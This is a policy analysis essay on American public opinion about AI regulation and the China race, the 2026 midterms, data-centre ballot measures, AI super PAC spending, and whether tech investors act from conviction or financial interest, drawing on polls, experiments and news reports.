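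Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI and 8% think it has done too much. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) describes a poll in which his company, Change Research, made voters choose between stricter rules and America's lead in AI.

| Survey | Sample | Question | Overall result | By party |
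|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in AI, from 0 to 10? | 72% chose 6 or more | Not reported |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 1,330 adult citizens | Has the government done too much, too little or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% said too little | Democrats 77%, independents 72%, Republicans 53% |
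| Swartz, for Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter AI rules, even if that could mean ceding the lead to China? | A majority chose stricter rules | Republicans were the least favourable, but more of them wanted the rules than opposed them |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it that the US is the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% said extremely or very | Republicans 54%, Democrats 34% |

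These results don't conflict. RAND and Pew asked people whether they wanted America to lead without mentioning what leading might cost, so a respondent could rate leadership 10 out of 10 and want strict rules as well. Many people probably do. If 72% value American leadership and 65% want more regulation, then at least

72 + 65 − 100 = 37%

want both. The two figures come from different samples about a year apart, so this is only a rough minimum. Change Research found the same overlap in a single poll of 2,299 voters in March 2025. A majority wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down, and a majority in each party also preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive.

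The forced choice is better evidence about priorities, but it is still an imprecise measure. Change Research asked about *potentially* ceding the lead, so a voter who agrees with Abiri that good rules cause little delay could choose the rules without expecting to lose anything. The question also left out how large the loss would be and which disasters the rules would prevent, so the answers can't show how bad voters think a Chinese victory would be compared with an AI catastrophe. The argument for hurrying depends on that comparison.

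Many voters also don't think America leads China in AI. Only 12% of Pew's respondents said the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36% said China was ahead, 18% said they were equal and 33% weren't sure. Both Republicans (30% to 17%) and Democrats (43% to 9%) were more likely to put China ahead than America. Trump, by contrast, says America is leading by a lot. People who think their country is behind might want it to hurry, or they might doubt that deregulation has done much good.

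### Party and age

Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump has. Among Democrats, 73% said she would, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. In each party, 22% thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

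Republicans and Democrats differ less about the dangers of AI than about what to do about them. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found equal concern in the two parties but different views on regulation. Jobs are an exception, since 50% of employed Democrats in the Annenberg survey worried about losing work or hours to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans. When Hawley warns about the jobs of truckers and clerical workers, he is therefore addressing a party whose voters worry less about their jobs than Democrats do.

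Age divides people more than party does on how much leading in AI matters. Only 26% of adults under 30 told Pew that it was extremely or very important, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. RAND found that, among people of similar age, sex and education, those who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership. Because RAND accounted for age, both findings can be true even though young people use AI so much. RAND also found that familiarity with AI made no difference to how much people worried about China leading, and inferred that this worry comes from a general view of China and has little to do with AI.

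### Messages about an arms race

Politicians who talk about a race presumably hope to change minds. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report from a research group then based at Oxford, describes an early experiment on whether such talk works. All the participants read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing else. Each of the other groups read one of three short news articles:

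- The nationalist article said America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The risk article said the race could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The "common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said whether they agreed that America should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view on investment barely predicted their view on cooperation.

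The nationalist article made little difference. Only the article with Musk's warning about risk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and its readers were more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. It isn't obvious why Hawking's warning didn't have the same effect, since both articles described the same danger. Musk's fame may have mattered, in which case the result would probably be different now that he is a prominent Republican donor.

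The experiment also can't show how people react when they first hear of a race, because the control group had already read that one was beginning. It shows only that further nationalist argument had little additional effect. The participants answered before ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the chip controls, so the result is mainly useful as history.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Participants chose between two imaginary proposals for regulating AI at a time. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international, so the researchers could work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

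Whether a proposal put safety or innovation first had the largest effect on people's choices. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first, so safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, although their government had gone furthest in the other direction. Unlike Change Research's question, the experiment didn't present a Chinese win as a consequence of choosing safety, so it doesn't show whether Americans would accept a rival's victory. But its results make it hard to argue that voters chose safety only because of how Change Research worded its question.

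### Internationalists, hawks and people who like AI

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who favoured cooperation on global problems, even when it reduced their country's sovereignty, had a stronger preference for international AI rules. This is unsurprising, since the attitude and the policy are nearly the same thing, but it suggests that nationalism affects who people want to make the rules. Thiel's and Vance's dislike of world government has a counterpart in public opinion. Americans as a whole showed no clear preference between national and international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and people in the other five countries preferred international ones.

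Left–right ideology, by contrast, predicted neither support for regulation nor the kind of rules people wanted. This result combines all seven countries, so it could hide a split within the United States. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in Brazil and China. Even so, the finding suggests that the gap between Republicans and Democrats has more to do with American parties than with being conservative.

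In the study, people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than others did, as Bannon would expect. But they were more eager to put governments rather than technology companies in charge, which doesn't fit his populist picture of an elite allied with Silicon Valley.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines attitudes to military uses of AI, where nationalism ought to matter most. It draws on an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, conducted in January 2026. Respondents judged six uses, from systems that advise on non-lethal tasks to weapons that kill without human approval. The strongest predictor of support was thinking that AI was beneficial in general, ahead of hawkish views on the use of force. Enthusiasm for AI and fear of China can therefore lead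 people to the same position, much as they did for the tech right and the security hawks.

People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of military AI, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that some people see the danger as a reason to have the weapons, as in an arms race. The survey measured attitudes at one moment, so it can't show that fear caused the support. Autonomous killing was the least popular use in every country, and Vance took little political risk when he told Air Force graduates that people must make life-and-death decisions.

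### Members of Congress

In September 2026 Newsweek published a scorecard that rates members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), using their votes, bills and public statements. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the two parties' averages are close on safety, regulation, national security, and jobs and the economy, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans average 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of Newsweek's reporting, gives the averages on national security as 4.4 for Republicans and 3.9 for Democrats. Both are high, which fits the similar language Biden's and Trump's officials used about China.

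Anusha Mathur, an editor at the news site NOTUS, reached a different conclusion in June 2026. *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorts 256 members into "positive", "critical" and "mixed". Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical, while fewer than 15% in each party took the opposite view.

The two counts measure different things. Newsweek scored each subject separately, while Mathur gave each member one label and included only the half of Congress with enough of a public record, who may have stronger views than the rest. Some of her evidence also concerned data centres, the one subject on which Newsweek found a wide gap. She cites an article by Senator Mike Lee of Utah in favour of faster permits for AI infrastructure as an example of what made a member "positive". But Lee also co-sponsored Hawley's GUARD Act to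 protect children from chatbots, and a single label does not show both positions.

Mathur admits that her method was subjective. She had originally classed a dozen more Democrats as critical, but moved them after their staff complained that "critical" was too simple. Only one Republican office asked her to change a label, and it wanted its boss to count as very positive. In June, Republicans in Congress were comfortable with their party being associated with AI, while many Democrats didn't want theirs to be seen as against it.

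The Republicans who replied gave both libertarian and nationalist reasons. Tom McClintock of California wrote that "the less government is involved in this, the better", while Andy Barr of Kentucky stressed competition with China.

*Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the parties also differ in what their bills regulate. It says Republican bills tend to target the models and their developers, while Democratic bills target people who misuse the models, for example by making fake videos of politicians. Hawley would make companies submit frontier models to the Energy Department before release, and Reason warns that this could lead to nationalisation. But the article's Republican examples are nearly all Hawley's bills, and he is an unusual Republican. His bills also have Democratic co-sponsors, most often Richard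 Blumenthal of Connecticut.

### How the hearings changed

Blumenthal and Hawley led the Senate subcommittee that held six hearings on the oversight of AI in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the stories witnesses told about AI in the 15 hours of testimony. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach argues that participants used their accounts of AI's past and future to favour certain kinds of regulation, and presented alternatives as anything from unworkable to anti-American.

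This supports the AI Now Institute's claim that nationalism shields the industry, and it shows that nationalism was being used this way before Trump returned to office. However, a study of themes depends on the researcher's reading, and Leach began from the view that the industry exaggerates what AI can do. She also studied what people said in the hearings, which doesn't establish that senators believed it. Hawley, for example, heard years of industry testimony and still wrote some of the strictest bills in Congress.

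R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the subcommittee's first hearing, in 2023, when OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for regulation, with a 2025 hearing at which Cruz and many others made beating China a top priority. The emphasis changed partly because Cruz, who has long favoured light rules, led the 2025 hearing, but Altman had also changed his approach.

House members describe a similar break. In 2024, a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Republicans could answer that cooperation continued after Trump took office, citing the Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws.

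### Data centres on the ballot

Nicastro's claim that voters hate data centres now has plenty of support. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin, 2026) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 76% of voters in the November 2026 midterms said they would oppose a new one in their community. Earlier polls found less opposition, partly because of how they asked the question. Annenberg found 49% opposed, but 30% chose its neutral option. Among those who took a side, 70% were opposed.

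On 3 November, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites the website Ballotpedia's count for the whole year, in which 46 of 47 decided measures went against developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people.

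These results are lopsided, but they come from places where opposition was already strong enough to get a question on the ballot. About half the measures were in Ohio. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 265,967 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. That is a small part of the national electorate, although the margin is close to the national exit poll's.

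Many of the measures were also milder than a ban. Some paused construction for 180 days. The most common kind, particularly in the Midwest, capped a site's electricity use, usually at 25 megawatts. That is enough for a small data centre for ordinary business computing but not for one that trains frontier models, which needs hundreds of megawatts. If enough towns pass such measures, local voters can slow AI development without any federal law. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American capacity, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* (2026).

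But few opponents of data centres mention the speed of AI. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports on an August 2026 survey that asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. The environment was raised by 28%, quality of life by 15% and bills by 10%. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI or the industry. A company that supplied its own power and used little water might win over some of these voters, but Sanders or Bannon would still object to what the computers were for.

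### Republicans who broke with Trump

Trump said in August that communities should reject data centres only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". But his own pollster, Tony Fabrizio, warned candidates in a leaked memo that "unqualified support for building more AI data centres is a losing position", according to the Irish Times.

Several prominent Republicans had already begun to support restrictions on AI development or data centres. Mike Rogers, Trump's choice for the Senate in Michigan, said the country must slow AI development. Ken Paxton, the party's Senate candidate in Texas, promised to ban data centres on rural land and end their tax breaks. Governor Greg Abbott, who in 2025 had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", announced a halt to new permits. In Congress, Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to stop companies passing the cost of grid upgrades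 on to households.

All four lost, though they might have lost by more if they hadn't changed position. Voters also had reasons to doubt them. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause existed "in name only", and the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits. Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown, ran advertisements calling him the face of data centres and won by about five points.

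Of the four, only Rogers had called for slower AI development. The others had changed their minds about buildings, taxes and electricity. A politician can do that and still support acceleration. Ron DeSantis, who was not on the ballot, has gone further by pressing for state AI regulation against the White House's wishes.

### Did boosters lose because of AI?

Newsweek reported on 4 November that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then had scores that marked them as AI boosters. It concluded that the lawmakers most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose.

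The figure means little without the share of boosters among *all* House Republicans. If 87% of the whole group were boosters, the losers would be a perfectly ordinary sample. Suppose that a share p of House Republicans are boosters and that AI had no effect on who lost. The chance that at least 13 of 15 losers would be boosters is then

15p¹⁴(1 − p) + 105p¹³(1 − p)² + p¹⁵.

| Boosters among all House Republicans | Expected among 15 losers | Chance of 13 or more |
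|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 | 0.4% |
| 70% | 10.5 | 13% |
| 80% | 12 | 40% |

A count of 13 boosters out of 15 would be striking if half of House Republicans were boosters, but it could easily be luck if the share were 70%, roughly what Mathur found with a different method. Newsweek's Republican average on data centres, 3.64, counts as "Lean Booster", so booster scores were probably common in the party.

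The Senate figure is even weaker. Newsweek says that two of the five defeated Republican senators had booster scores, but it reports this as 60% instead of 40%. It seems to have added a third senator because she received industry money, which is a different measure.

The Democratic wave makes the comparison harder. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and ended up with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Republicans support data centres more than Democrats do, so boosters would have lost more often that year even if nobody had voted on AI. The Republicans who lose in a wave also mostly come from close districts. One of Newsweek's 13 was Brian Fitzpatrick, whose Pennsylvania district Harris had narrowly carried in 2024.

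Voters had many other reasons to punish the party in power. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump and reported that most voters said his tariffs had hurt the economy and attacking Iran was the wrong decision. In the NBC poll, 23% called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, but people can name several factors. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres weren't the most crucial issue, and that most Republicans opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

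Critics of the industry make Newsweek's mistake in reverse. Slade and colleagues, who write for the left-wing media organisation More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans, but don't say how many supporters lost. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University whose polling found that 55% of Ohioans opposed local data centres, cautioned against reading the results as simple cause and effect in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

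The August survey is better evidence that the issue helped Democrats. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents are more likely to be Democrats, but the link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. Causation could still run the other way, since someone who had turned against Trump might also have turned against the data centres he kept praising.

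A fairer test would compare Republicans in similar districts. If boosters lost several more points than sceptics in districts that Trump won by five points in 2024, AI would be a plausible reason. The comparison should use changes in vote share for every Republican who ran, because a list of losers leaves out the boosters who won.

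## Are investors' views conviction or financial interest?

Technology investors who campaign for light AI regulation also own companies that would profit from it. Critics such as Srnicek attribute their politics to what those companies need, while the investors say they believe in markets. A Washington Post analysis, summarised by FlowingData (2025), found that technology billionaires moved towards the Republicans because the party suited both their "often-libertarian ideals" and their companies' finances. The analysis may well be right, but it doesn't show which reason matters more, and on most AI laws either reason would lead an investor to the same vote and the same donation.

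The two explanations make different predictions only where belief and profit conflict. An investor driven by conviction should oppose regulation even in industries where he owns nothing, should have held his views before he had a fortune to protect, and should sometimes accept a loss for them. If financial interest drives him, he should hold his principles less firmly when they lose him money, and he may change parties when a government starts to cost him money.

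### Founders, florists and students

In *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra tested these predictions with the 2017 survey that American Affairs cites. They drew a random sample of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies, and invited 4,245 of them to take part. Of the 691 who replied (16%), they analysed the answers of the 603 who were American citizens or residents. Most were millionaires. For comparison, they also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

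The founders were liberal on most subjects. About 75% had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 9% Donald Trump. More immigration was favoured by 56%, and 83% wanted higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, which some of them would have had to pay. But 74% wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors. When the researchers offered four combinations of policies, 60% of the founders chose to tax the wealthy for social programmes without tightly regulating business. No other group in the original survey had a majority for that combination.

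The researchers asked some respondents whether it was fair for Uber to charge more at busy times, and 93% of the founders said yes. They asked others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Of the founders, 96% said yes, while about 60% of Democrats and Republicans in the general public said it was unfair. Technology founders gain nothing from expensive flowers, so their answer looks like a real belief about markets.

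In another experiment, however, the founders' opposition to regulation was weaker when someone else's industry was at stake. On a scale from 1 to 4, their average agreement that regulation does more harm than good was 2.9 for the technology industry and 2.6 for business in general, but 2.2 for drug companies and 2.1 for finance. The researchers point out that Democratic donors also objected more to regulating technology. But the donors' answer barely changed when the question was about drug companies, while the founders became clearly more willing to regulate those companies.

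The researchers also surveyed Stanford students, most of whom had no company to protect yet. Among computer science students, 57% chose the combination of policies most popular with founders, compared with 39% of biology students. This supports the conviction explanation, though a student who plans to found a company can already think like an owner. But the computer science students resembled other Democrats in their views on unions, so founders may acquire theirs when they become employers.

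Broockman and colleagues conclude that values matter in addition to financial interests. Their evidence is good for the general dislike of regulation but weaker for AI. They surveyed founders rather than investors, almost six years before ChatGPT. Holiday prices also affect only the buyer and the seller, so someone can defend them without having any view on a technology that might harm people who never bought it.

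### When politics costs investors money

Venture capital offers another test, because investors who let politics influence their choices should earn less. *Partisan Bias in Venture Capital Financing* (Wu, Symitsi and Bozos, 2024) matched American investments from 2000 to 2021 with records of political donations. Investors were more likely to back a chief executive who shared their politics, but the companies they backed in this way were less likely to go public or be acquired, and took longer when they did. *Political Polarization and Venture Capital Investment* (Chen, Cumming and colleagues, 2025) also found that investors who preferred politically similar partners had worse results.

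The question remains open, because Homroy and Mkrtchyan found that shared politics was associated with better results, including more public share sales and fewer failures. Paaso (2025), in *Discussion of Homroy and Mkrtchyan (2025)*, doubted some of their estimates, such as a doubling of the chance of a public share sale. Even if the first two papers are right, the investors probably didn't know that their politics were costing them money. A preference for like-minded people is also different from a conviction about how governments should treat AI.

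### The move to Trump

In a July 2024 video, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump as the right choice for "little tech", their name for startups. Fortune (2024) reported that both described themselves as long-time Democrats. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, says Horowitz was shocked by a Democratic proposal to tax unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of assets the owner hasn't sold. If a founder's shares rose in value from $10 million to $110 million, a 25% tax on the gain would cost $25 million, even though the founder had received no cash and might not be able to sell the shares.

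Founders in the 2017 survey already disliked regulation, but three-quarters of them supported Clinton, so that dislike can't by itself explain why some later turned to Trump. In the meantime, Democratic policy on taxes, cryptocurrencies and AI had changed, and supporting the party had become more expensive for investors. This timing fits financial interest better than conviction, although someone who sincerely believed in startups could also have concluded that Democrats had turned against startups.

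Financial interest didn't lead every investor to support Trump. Leslie Feinzaig, who founded the group "VCs for Kamala", appealed to the same interests as Horowitz, but in support of Harris. She told Fortune (2024) that it was very hard for young companies to grow "in an unpredictable institutional environment".

Most of the industry didn't follow Andreessen either. Shortly before the endorsement, Pirate Wires (2024) calculated that the leading venture capitalists had given $11.9 million to Democrats and $2.8 million to Republicans that year. Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley’s Swing to the Right* (2025) quotes a Wall Street Journal estimate that about 80% of donations from the communications and electronics sector went to Democrats in the last election cycle. Yet according to Newser's *A Look at How Billionaires Are Quietly Swaying Elections*, more than 80% of the money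 that the 100 wealthiest Americans gave to federal campaigns in 2024 went to Republicans.

These figures are compatible because a few very large gifts can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. If 99 founders each give $10,000 to Democrats and one gives $10 million to Republicans, 91% of the money goes to Republicans even though 99% of the donors gave to Democrats. Totals therefore show what the richest donors want and are a poor guide to what the typical founder believes.

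### The super PACs of 2026

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, wants light federal rules that override state laws. It copied the method of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that builds up a huge fund, rewards allies in both parties and punishes opponents. Public First, which wants stricter rules, began a few months later to oppose Leading the Future.

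The main figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis of election filings for The Intercept.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million) and other supporters of AI safety |
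| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Primary involving Alex Bores | About $8 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The totals aren't exact. Molly White's Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that Stan cites, counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' totals are probably higher because they include other spending, such as advertising in state races. Some of the money is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) relays The Intercept's finding that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. The network also includes a nonprofit that can run issue ads without naming its donors, according to HR NEWS's *AI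 Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

Elon Musk spent over $445 million, far more than either network. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that about $224 million of his money supported Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. They also count $116 million from Andreessen and Horowitz, mostly for Republicans. Much of that money therefore went to causes other than Leading the Future.

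Musk's spending is weak evidence of his views on AI, because his companies also depend on the government for contracts, permits and subsidies. His record on regulation is better evidence. In 2024 he supported California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, even though it could have applied to his own company, xAI.

### Where the money went

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to a single Democratic contest in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. Sledge found that only about 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The analysis appeared five days before the vote, so it doesn't include the final spending.

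Sledge reports that campaign finance experts thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Leading the Future's explanation, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, was that money goes further in primaries, where it can make a candidate's name known and influence their approach to AI. Both explanations are plausible. Late in the campaign, Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee did spend $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

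Leading the Future's 41 wins look much better than Public First's 10, but they mostly reflect the races it chose. Suppose that 40 of its 48 candidates had safe seats and a 98% chance of winning, while the other eight were in close races and had a 25% chance. The expected number of wins would be

40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 41.2,

even if its money had no effect at all. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which relays reporting by WIRED, says that most of the money went to candidates who were already expected to win and that the network lost most of its riskier bets. Public First backed several Republicans who lost in a Democratic wave, so its record isn't a fair measure either.

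A candidate's victory also doesn't guarantee the policy the donor wanted. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too. The network spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

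The record doesn't show what the money prevented. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to frighten legislators out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". If this worked, the result would be bills that nobody introduced. Buying access to legislators in safe seats can also be worthwhile, because blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one. A spokesman for the network said after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

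This pattern fits financial interest better than ideology. Donors who want to change what a party believes usually support committed allies and challengers, while companies that want access support likely winners in both parties. But someone who sincerely thought AI regulation would be a disaster might also support likely winners in both parties if that seemed the best way to stop it.

OpenAI employees' behaviour is easier to interpret. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman abandoned a planned gift of another $25 million to Leading the Future after staff strongly objected. Many OpenAI employees own shares and could expect to profit from light regulation, so their protest is some evidence of conviction. They gave up little by objecting, though, and some may have cared mainly about their employer's reputation.

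### China as a lobbying argument

An earlier use of the race argument offers a similar test of motive. Transformer notes that Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square to court the Chinese government two years before he warned senators about Chinese competitors. He sounded alarmed about China once he faced regulation at home. Many Americans became more hostile to China in those years, but few of them could use that hostility to argue against regulating their own companies.

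Companies that sell to the armed forces had a more direct interest. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won a deal worth $249 million. Their warnings may have been sincere, since people who fear China have a reason to work for defence companies.

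The same argument then appeared in campaigns against safety laws. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025, and its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its recommendations for the AI Action Plan and tied every proposal to China.

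Restricting chip exports is a case where acting on the race argument would cost companies money. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, opposed stronger controls. A company that truly believed a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe should be willing to lose some foreign business to prevent one. Its owners could reply, as Sacks does, that selling American technology is how America wins. A trade association's position is also a compromise between its members. Still, Meta paid for warnings about China when they were used to argue for less regulation, while its trade association resisted a rule that hawks consider the best way to slow China down.

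### Aschenbrenner's fund

Transformer describes Leopold Aschenbrenner as someone for whom the AI race became a lucrative investment thesis. His fund, which has the same name as his essay *Situational Awareness*, mostly buys shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies that stand to gain if his predictions are right. It began in 2024 with about $225 million, according to Protos' *Leopold Aschenbrenner is back to losing money in AI stocks* (2026). Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

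The hedge fund Situational Awareness survived, contrary to Jacobin's report that it collapsed. Reuters reported in *Citadel buys most of hedge fund Situational Awareness’ stock holdings* (The Business Times, 2026) that the fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026. AI shares then fell sharply in July, and the fund, which had borrowed heavily, had to sell most of its shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. Situational Awareness kept about $10 billion, including a stake in Anthropic worth about $5 billion.

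Reuters puts the fund's peak size at about $20 billion, while CNBC reports $45 billion, a figure that Singh (2026) repeats in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*. The larger number may include borrowed money.

The Wall Street Journal later saw a letter to the fund's investors. According to am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成*, a Hong Kong report on the letter, the fund lost 65% between July and September but was still up 88.5% since the start of the year. This agrees with the Reuters figure. An investor who put in $100 in January had $539 by the end of June and about $189 by the end of September. Someone who joined at the end of June had $35 left of every $100. The fund's largest reported shareholding, in the Australian company SharonAI, then lost 58% of its value in October, though Aschenbrenner may have sold it by then.

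Aschenbrenner published his predictions before he started the fund, then staked his career on them. This is good evidence that he believed his forecast of enormous spending on AI, but not that he believed in the policy he recommended, since someone could buy the same shares and think that racing China was a terrible idea.

Aschenbrenner expects the government to take over the development of superintelligence. Although that looks costly for an AI investor, it could still benefit most of the companies he favours, because a government project would also need chips and power stations. A slowdown in AI progress would hurt them. Six investments linked to his fund fell by 5% to 8% on the first trading day after Amodei called for slower progress in September. Protos blames Amodei's essay, though many investors were already selling AI shares. Aschenbrenner has since told his clients that the fund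 has never had better opportunities, and that "a civilization of alien geniuses" will arrive in 2028 unless somebody bans AI. He may well believe this, but he also earns money when his clients do.

### The funders of regulation

People who want stricter rules have money at stake too. Besides Amodei's own gift, Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First. Sledge reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. The restriction has limited force, because if Anthropic pays for the group's research and staff, other donors can pay for its political work.

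Regulation could help Anthropic if it burdened competitors more, and restrictions on Chinese laboratories would remove some of those competitors. But Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, the architect of California's AI safety law, which also applies to Anthropic. Amodei's call for a slowdown is a better test of motive, because he made it while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24* (2026) reports that Amodei's and Altman's comments fed investors' fears of a slowdown. A chief executive who cared only about the share price would have waited until after the sale. But the warning also advertised how powerful Anthropic's products were, so it may have hurt the company less than it seems.

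Foundations can influence policy without selling anything. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, partly on reducing the risk of global catastrophes. It funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre where several of the people behind Biden's chip controls had worked. It also funded a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's founder joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

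The foundation is also Transformer's main funder. The article on the lobbying history of the race discloses this and criticises officials and research groups that the foundation supported, which makes it more credible. Its evidence about the AI companies comes mostly from public statements, contracts and advertisements that readers can check.

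## How ideas became United States policy, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 Donald Trump's administration loosened federal AI policy, tried to override state AI laws, refused a joint international slowdown and then asked AI companies to police themselves. Four explanations could account for these decisions, and each makes different predictions:

- **Nationalist belief.** If officials mainly want America to beat China and govern itself, they should be willing to impose costs on American companies for the sake of security.
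- **Libertarian belief.** If they think governments regulate badly, they should dislike subsidies and federal threats as much as safety laws.
- **Industry access.** If the executives and investors who can reach Trump get their way, policy should follow their requests and change when the requests change.
- **Dependence on AI investment.** If Trump needs data-centre spending and rising share prices to support the economy, he should protect them even when national security points the other way.

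All four can be true at once, so a decision is informative only where they would have led to different outcomes.

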